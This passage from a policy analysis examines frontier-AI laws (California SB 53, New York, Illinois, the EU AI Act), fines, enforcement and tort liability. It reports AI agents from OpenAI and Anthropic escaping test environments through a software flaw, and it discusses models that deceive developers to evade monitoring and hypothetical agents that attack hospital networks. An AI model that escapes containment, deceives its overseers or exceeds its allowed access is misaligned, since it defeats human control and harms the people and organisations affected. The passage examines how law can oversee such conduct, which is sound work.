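- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury;
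- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report under California's rule. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the agents escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw in internal software. A prosecutor could call this a deceptive way around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software flaw is not deception. On that reading, a developer could keep such a breach to itself without breaking the rule.

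OpenAI disclosed the breach. New York and Illinois will require faster reports from January 2027, but they use the same four definitions, so a 72-hour deadline would not have helped if the breach met none of them.

Other parts of SB 53 could still apply. OpenAI would violate the law if its framework promised to monitor models during internal tests and it failed to do so. It would also violate the law if it made a materially misleading public statement about its safeguards, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

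### Fines next to revenue

California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the "large" tier, and about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its rate of $17 billion in the third quarter.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the EU's maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum grows with the company once turnover passes €500 million. The table assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic keep earning at their third-quarter rates for a year.

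| Yearly revenue | California's maximum per violation, as a share of revenue | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | About €15 million |
| $40 billion (OpenAI) | 0.0025% | $1.2 billion |
| $68 billion (Anthropic) | 0.0015% | $2 billion |

Suppose a company of OpenAI's size could earn an extra $100 million by cutting short the tests its framework promises. Even if California were certain to catch it and impose the full fine, the company would be $99 million better off. In the EU, a fine of $1.2 billion would make the shortcut unprofitable if the chance of paying it were above about 8 percent:

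$100 million / $1.2 billion ≈ 0.083

A regulator will rarely impose the maximum, so the real gap in deterrence is probably smaller. California can also count several violations separately. Three violations could bring fines of up to $3 million there and up to $7 million in New York or Illinois, where the maximum is $3 million each for the second and third. A developer that cares only about the fine has almost no reason to obey the state laws, though a company may fear bad publicity more than any of these sums.

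Fines for failing to register are smaller still. A large developer that never files its statement in New York or Illinois risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, in addition to its share of the regulator's costs.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million for violations of the act, such as failing to report a disaster. The cap does not limit what victims could claim in tort. Schwarcz and Wolff describe it as a cap on penalties for incidents that kill more than 50 people, which makes the law sound more lenient than it is.

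The state laws also have an enforcement gap below the revenue threshold. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large developers, so an attorney general would need some other law to fine this developer for failing to comply.

### Who can go to court

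New York and Illinois state expressly that their laws give private parties no right to sue over a violation. In California, only the Attorney General can recover the civil penalty. If a developer hides an accident and the flaw that caused it later shuts down a hospital, the hospital has to bring an ordinary tort claim.

SB 53 lets employees who handle critical safety risks sue if the developer retaliates against them for telling the authorities or their superiors about a serious danger or a violation. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can order the developer to pay a successful employee's legal fees. These protections may matter more than the fines, because an employee who knows about a skipped test is often the only person outside management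 who does. Illinois also bans retaliation, but its act creates no new right to sue.

In Europe, people can send complaints about AI systems to the AI Office, and businesses that build on a general-purpose model can report its developer. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026. The Commission said at the time that individuals could enforce the ban directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The statement did not cover the duties on systemic-risk models, which the Commission enforces.

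### The record so far

The EU has taken more enforcement steps, even though its powers are only four months old. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

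The copyright requests are the closest thing to a public measure of compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says they went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor talked informally with the AI Office. It puts the number at more than 30, though that may include the companies that received safety questions. Either way, a sizable group had not published this fairly simple document a year after the requirement took effect, though some may have only older models, which have a later deadline.

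The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins and received their answers on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that officials planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had fined neither company.

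Any case will have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for some research and development done before a product is on the market, because the break-ins happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the break-ins. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's argument looks stronger for the OpenAI model that was already on sale when it escaped than for the unreleased one, because OpenAI could hardly treat a model it was selling as research alone.

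California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), refers to California laws in general and does not mention SB 53. By then, OpenAI had reviewed its models' behavior and found that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The company told reporters it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organizations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

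California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 15. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. SB 53 bans some misleading statements, but so do older laws that apply to every business. The suit is therefore better evidence that California will act against a frontier developer than that it needed SB 53 to do so.

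California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53, and New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce their laws. There is no official count of incidents, because reports to the states are confidential and the first yearly summaries are due in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

A useful test of the law's effect would compare what developers do with what their frameworks promise. Counting published frameworks would reveal little, because the main developers were already publishing them voluntarily before SB 53. No systematic comparison appears to exist yet, though the Illinois audits could provide one after they start in 2028.

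### Paperwork or useful information?

Critics fear that developers will write long documents and change nothing. This fear has some basis in the state laws, since a company can comply by promising little and the fines are tiny. In Europe, researchers and civil society groups had a similar worry about enforcement, and before the AI Office gained its powers they urged the Commission to use penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups involved, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* likewise argues that early decisions will determine whether companies take the code of practice seriously.

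The best defense of these laws is that they produce information nobody else collects. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, has said that SB 1047 was more about liability and SB 53 more about transparency. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of the shift toward transparency. They blame some of the failures of cyberattack insurance on missing data. A 2022 federal law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks, but Schwarcz and Wolff think governments could have started requiring reports twenty years earlier if they had not relied on insurers to gather the data. They want AI reporting to begin soon enough to avoid a similar delay.

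To price the risk of an AI break-in, insurers need to know how often break-ins happen and what they cost, but the state laws meet only part of this need. The state reports are confidential, so insurers will get only anonymized yearly totals. The laws also define an incident narrowly, which makes the totals less useful. If forty models escaped from test environments in one year without deceiving their developers or hurting anyone, the official count could be zero. Near misses like these are also the warnings a legislature would most want before a disaster.

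Legislators and the public should learn more from the published documents. Anyone can compare two developers' frameworks, see which abilities each tests for, and notice when one lowers its standards. A family that sues a developer can find out what the developer promised without waiting for discovery. Confidential reports can also help officials directly, because states can share them with other agencies and the federal government.

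New York can fix some of the weaknesses without a new statute. Its office has the power to consider requiring more reporting, including on what happened after an incident. A rule that covered escapes from test environments, even when nobody was hurt, would help insurers and legislators more than a longer framework would.

### Who checks the documents

The agencies that receive this material have to understand it. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Illinois has given the job to a similar agency, and New York chose its financial regulator. SB 53 requires California's agency to review the reports but does not give it the power to test a model or stop a release.

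California's Attorney General has been building his own expertise. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that he described an AI oversight program to Reuters in February 2026. Lawyers can subpoena a developer's test results, but they need specialists to judge whether the tests were good.

Money should be less of a problem in New York and Illinois, where large developers pay for the regulator. If an office employed 20 specialists at $300,000 each, six developers splitting the cost equally would pay $1 million apiece, which is very little compared with what they spend on computing. SB 53 has no such charge, so California's work has to compete with other state spending for funds. Even a well-funded office has to compete with the developers for staff.

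The EU has more technical support. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the office's lead scientific adviser. In September 2026, however, the Commission was still building secure environments for examining the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Virkkunen has said that the models are increasingly hard to evaluate and that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time. A proposed EU regulation would specify how the Commission can obtain a model's source code and weights for an evaluation, according to the law firm CMS.

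The number of staff regulators need depends heavily on how many models they try to check. As a rough estimate, if a serious evaluation takes five specialists four weeks, each one requires 20 weeks of work. Examining all 165 models that one forecast expects to be above the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028 would take 3,300 weeks of work, or more than 70 people for a year. Testing two models a year from each of the ten companies that received safety questions would take 400 weeks, or about nine people. Touzet has urged regulators to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. A small team could do that on these estimates, but it would have little time left to examine a newcomer's cheaper model that turned out to be just as dangerous.

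## How liability and size-tiered rules can be combined

Regulators will miss some dangerous models, and the states' fines are small for the largest developers. Lawsuits can partly offset both weaknesses, because damages grow with the harm and victims notice accidents that inspectors missed. How well this works depends on how courts can use a safety statute and whether Congress leaves state tort law in place.

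### How a safety statute enters a lawsuit

A victim can sometimes rely on a statute in a negligence suit even if the statute itself gives victims no right to sue. Under negligence per se, a court adopts the legislature's rule as the standard of care. The claimant then only has to prove that the defendant broke the rule and that this caused the injury. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy after dark without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself. California presumes negligence from the violation but lets the defendant offer an excuse, and some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence.

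Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test each model's hacking skills for six weeks, but stops after four. The model later breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down, seriously injuring ten patients. SB 53 requires large developers to keep such promises, so the patients could point to the violation in a lawsuit. They would still have to show that the two skipped weeks of testing would have exposed the danger.

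The developer's best answer is that the statute was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. Their owner lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, and ten injured patients fall far short of its casualty threshold of more than 50. Their claim might therefore fail for the same reason, and a claim by the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot almost certainly would.

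Claimants may not be able to use violations of the state frontier-developer laws as proof of negligence. New York and Illinois bar private suits over violations of their acts, and California lets only its Attorney General collect the penalty, but all three preserve claims under other law. The patients would therefore sue for ordinary negligence and offer the violation as proof. A judge could allow that, or could infer from the limits on enforcement that the legislature did not want violations to decide damages cases.

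Violating a statute usually hurts a defendant more than complying with it helps. Courts generally treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that the defendant should have done more. Compliance with SB 53 is weak evidence because the developer wrote most of the rules it follows. Federal standards can carry more weight. Texas law, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question. If Congress set such a standard for frontier models, and courts treated models as products, developers could claim this protection even if the federal act did not mention lawsuits.

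Published frameworks also help show what is customary in the industry. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls xAI's framework bare-bones and says its competitors typically disclose more. If an xAI model hurt someone after the company skipped a test its competitors promise to run, a claimant could use their frameworks to show that the test was practical. Custom is less useful as a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), barges were lost in a gale while towed by tugs that had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Learned Hand held the tug owners liable, even though most owners did not supply radios. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

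Mandatory incident reports can prove in a lawsuit what a developer knew. Suppose a developer tells Illinois in March that a model deceived its monitoring system and escaped from a test. In June, a similar escape damages a hospital's computers. The state keeps the report confidential, but a court could probably still order the developer to hand over its own copy.

This may tempt companies to interpret "incident" narrowly. Congress addressed a similar problem in transport by barring claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, though they can still prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of what went wrong without hiding the event itself.

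### One accident under four designs

Consider a developer whose framework promises two weeks of testing, including tests by an outside laboratory, before each release. It keeps the promise and sells an agent that maintains computer networks. A flaw leads the agent to shut down a chain of hospitals, and the deaths, injuries and other losses come to $300 million. Two more weeks of testing would have cost $4 million and cut the chance of this accident from 5 percent to 2 percent:

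(0.05 − 0.02) × $300 million = $9 million

The developer was therefore negligent under Hand's formula, although it did everything its framework required. The table shows the result under four ways of combining statutes with tort law, and what would change if a criminal customer had used the agent to attack the hospitals.

| Design | The agent malfunctions | A customer uses it to attack the hospitals |
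|---|---|---|
| Statute as a minimum, with tort law above it | Developer pays if victims prove it should have tested more | Developer pays only if the misuse was foreseeable and its safeguards were inadequate |
| Certification in return for protection from misuse claims | Same as above | Certified developer does not pay |
| Strict liability above a size threshold | Large developer pays without proof of carelessness | Depends on whether the statute covers misuse |
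| Extra damages for failing to investigate | Ordinary damages only, because an outside laboratory tested the agent | Ordinary damages only, if the developer is liable at all |

California has the first arrangement now, and New York and Illinois will have it from January. Its advantage is that a developer can't limit its liability by writing an undemanding framework. Its weakness is that nobody in a real case would know the 5 and 2 percent figures, so experts for each side would give the jury different numbers, and the developer would learn only after the accident whether two weeks had been enough.

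### Protection in return for a certificate

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary certification scheme that would give developers more certainty. Government would authorize and oversee private bodies, which would check that developers met a heightened standard of care. The law would then protect a certified developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply.

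The hospitals' patients could sue as before if the agent malfunctioned. But if a criminal customer directed the attack, the patients could not sue the developer, even if the developer had skipped a safeguard required under Hand's formula. They would probably recover nothing, since few criminals can pay $300 million. Potential victims benefit from this bargain only if certification prevents more attacks than the threat of lawsuits would have.

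That depends on how strict the private bodies are. Bullock worries that auditors paid by the companies they audit, as in Illinois, will compete to be the least demanding. He thinks only the uncertain prospect of tort liability would then discourage a company from hiring an auditor that approves everything. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this kind of competition, but it would also remove much of that deterrent. Government would have to supervise the certifiers closely, which takes some of the expertise that Ball doubts a traditional regulator could build quickly enough.

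California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would similarly have given developers certified by state-approved private bodies a defense in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year.

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would require less of developers in return. It would protect them from liability for errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients, if the developer publishes technical information about the model. The protection would not cover recklessness. A patient harmed by an AI system's wrong diagnosis would have to sue the doctor, who has much less control over the model. The act probably would not apply to the hospital outage, because no professional was using the agent to advise a client. Large developers would have to do little more to gain this immunity, since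 SB 53 already requires them to publish much of the same information.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, keeps Ball's private verifiers but protects the verifiers instead of the developers. The bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those that also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that its models' expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. This test differs from Hand's formula, which weighs the cost of one more precaution against its benefit. A very useful model could pass the bill's test even if its developer had skipped a cheap safeguard.

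Victims of a catastrophe could still sue the developer, but they could hardly ever sue the verifier. They would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and a verifier that followed its obligations under the act could not be liable. But the government could revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

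Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach to verification and had Ball as a fellow, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a fixed rule could. Some protection for verifiers is reasonable, because no auditor could pay for a $200 billion disaster. But the bill protects careless verifiers completely for catastrophic losses and not at all for smaller ones. The immunity would apply if a model's cyberattack seriously injured sixty people, but not if it injured ten. A cap on verifiers' liability would give them a reason to be careful in both cases.

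### Thresholds for liability and for insurance

A legislature could also apply a stricter liability rule only to large developers. SB 1047 limited its duty of care to a size tier, and a similar law could impose strict liability on companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The hospitals' patients would then recover $300 million from a large developer without arguing about weeks of testing, but patients hurt by a smaller company's identical agent would still have to prove carelessness. That difference would be hard to justify to them, and Weinrib's theory rules out this kind of inequality between private parties.

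Compulsory insurance avoids this problem because every victim keeps the same claim, and only the developer's duty to show that it can pay varies. But company size is a poor trigger for that duty. A trillion-dollar developer could pay for a $300 million loss from its own funds, but an uninsured start-up with $20 million in assets would leave 93 percent of it unpaid. The duty should therefore depend on how much harm a developer's models could do relative to its assets. It would then apply to the start-up, and also to a trillion-dollar developer whose model could cause a $10 trillion disaster.

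### Extra damages for not looking

The extra damages Ramakrishnan suggests would depend on what the developer tried to find out. They would add nothing in the hospital case, because the developer hired an outside laboratory. If the framework had instead promised only one week of tests by the developer's own staff, and the developer had kept that promise, it would still have complied with SB 53. But if it lost the lawsuit, it would owe more than the $300 million loss, which would make promising little expensive.

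A developer would pay such damages only if victims won, but a statute that requires audits could make the damages more useful. From 2028, Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation if it skips its yearly audit. If the state also doubled the damages the developer owed for harm that a proper audit might have prevented, skipping the audit could cost it another $300 million in this case. Regulators could fine the developer before any accident, and the threat of double damages would be large enough to matter.

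Extra damages could vary with a developer's size without changing what victims must prove. When deciding whether to award them, a court could expect a billion-dollar developer to hire independent investigators but accept careful in-house tests from a start-up whose models pose little danger. The start-up's victims would still receive full compensation for their losses.

### Two precedents from medicine

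All four designs rely at least partly on state tort law, which Congress can displace. Whether a federal statute does so depends heavily on its wording, as two Supreme Court decisions a year apart show.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected Charles Riegel's main claims against the manufacturer of a catheter that burst during his heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale, after a type of review that takes about 1,200 hours on average. The federal statute on medical devices bars states from imposing any "requirement" that differs from or adds to the federal ones, and the Court held that a duty under tort law is such a requirement. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a jury sees the injured patient but not those who benefited from the same design.

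The Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but a Vermont jury found its warning inadequate. The Court upheld the verdict because Congress had not written a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. It added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits help uncover dangers the agency has missed.

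If Congress copied the medical device statute for AI, a developer with federal approval could defeat the hospital patients' claims even if more testing had plainly been worthwhile. If it followed the drug model, approval would set only a minimum standard, and the patients could still sue.

### What Washington has proposed

Congress has not overridden state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026, the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting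 state laws like Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The table gives the likely effect of the main federal efforts on claims under common law, which includes most of tort law.

| Federal effort | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on common-law claims |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | In force | None directly; it targets state AI laws |
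| White House framework (March 2026) | A request to Congress | Could end claims over customers' misuse |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Discussion draft, since split into several bills | Probably spares ordinary negligence; could block new duties aimed at developers |
| FTC statement (July 2026) | Proposed | None directly; its example is a state statute |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | In committee; sponsors rewriting it | Probably spares ordinary negligence; could block some failure-to-warn claims |

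The White House framework would keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. But it says states should not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). If Congress wrote that into law and courts treated damages as a penalty, developers would get the protection Ball proposes without having to earn a certificate.

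The Great American AI Act would block state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years, with an exception for generally applicable laws. No existing preemption law uses that phrase, and Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, whatever the state calls it. An ordinary negligence suit should survive. A new rule that applied only to AI developers, such as the duty Ramakrishnan proposes on releasing agents, would be at greater risk of being blocked, because the draft act's definition of development includes deciding that a model is safe enough to release.

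The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It targets laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The act exempts generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. But its text does not mention common-law claims and, like the device statute in *Riegel*, it uses the word "requirement". A developer sued for failing to warn about a catastrophic danger could therefore argue that only federal law governs such disclosures. A state law that doubled damages for skipping an audit would be even more vulnerable to preemption.

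Congress could remove this doubt with one sentence. The federal boat safety law, for example, provides that compliance does not relieve anyone of liability at common law. Ball (2025) drafted a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, that combined a three-year pause on some state AI rules with the stated aim of reinforcing the common law.

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November. On November 19, his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, instead proposed "floor preemption", which would let state laws survive if they were more protective than the federal act. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Someone would still have to decide which state laws were more protective.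 For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but define incidents so narrowly that it received very few.

### The arguments over preemption

Industry groups want one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they need to do it. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but more than nine-tenths of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption.

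Schruers' example is a good argument against conflicting statutes but a weaker one against tort claims. Manufacturers have long sold the same goods under fifty states' tort laws, and a developer can usually satisfy all of them by being careful enough for the strictest. Scalia's point about juries is more serious, because one state's verdict can force a design change that affects users everywhere.

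Many state lawmakers reply that Congress is too slow. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia wrote a frontier AI bill that died in the state Senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He and 202 other lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter in June against a three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

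Bullock gives a stronger reason for federal rules: no state can match the federal government's ability to write and enforce technical standards. The FRONTIER Act would also improve on the states' reporting rules by counting any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. It would therefore cover breaches like the one at Hugging Face more clearly. But Bullock fears that broad preemption would lock in a 2026 law while the technology kept changing.

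Claimants and their supporters want it to be easier to sue. Trahan has proposed a second bill, the CLAIM Act, to help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Paul Ohm told senators that consumers should be able to sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack. He would limit strict liability to serious physical injuries and deaths (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Strict liability would therefore help the hospital patients but not a company like Hugging Face, which would have to rely on the new right to sue.

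The dispute over disclosure laws also matters to claimants. If Congress replaced state-required reports and audits with stronger federal ones, victims would have better evidence, and state courts could treat a violation of the federal act as negligence per se. If Congress removed the state rules and put little in their place, victims could still sue but would find it harder to prove their cases.

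Some developers accept federal rules in place of state ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating a draft bill. The bill would require testing and independent evaluation, let the government block dangerous releases with a judge's approval, and override certain state laws.

The election has made broad preemption less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats are preparing bills on testing and company liability, but they would be about 30 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of overriding a veto. A new liability law therefore probably needs the president's signature or many Republican votes.

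For now, the medical cases support keeping tort claims. The device maker in *Riegel* won immunity under a system in which federal experts had studied the product in detail before anyone could buy it. No federal agency does that for frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act would not require developers to get approval before release. Removing tort claims now would give developers the protection that medical device makers have without the review that helps justify it.
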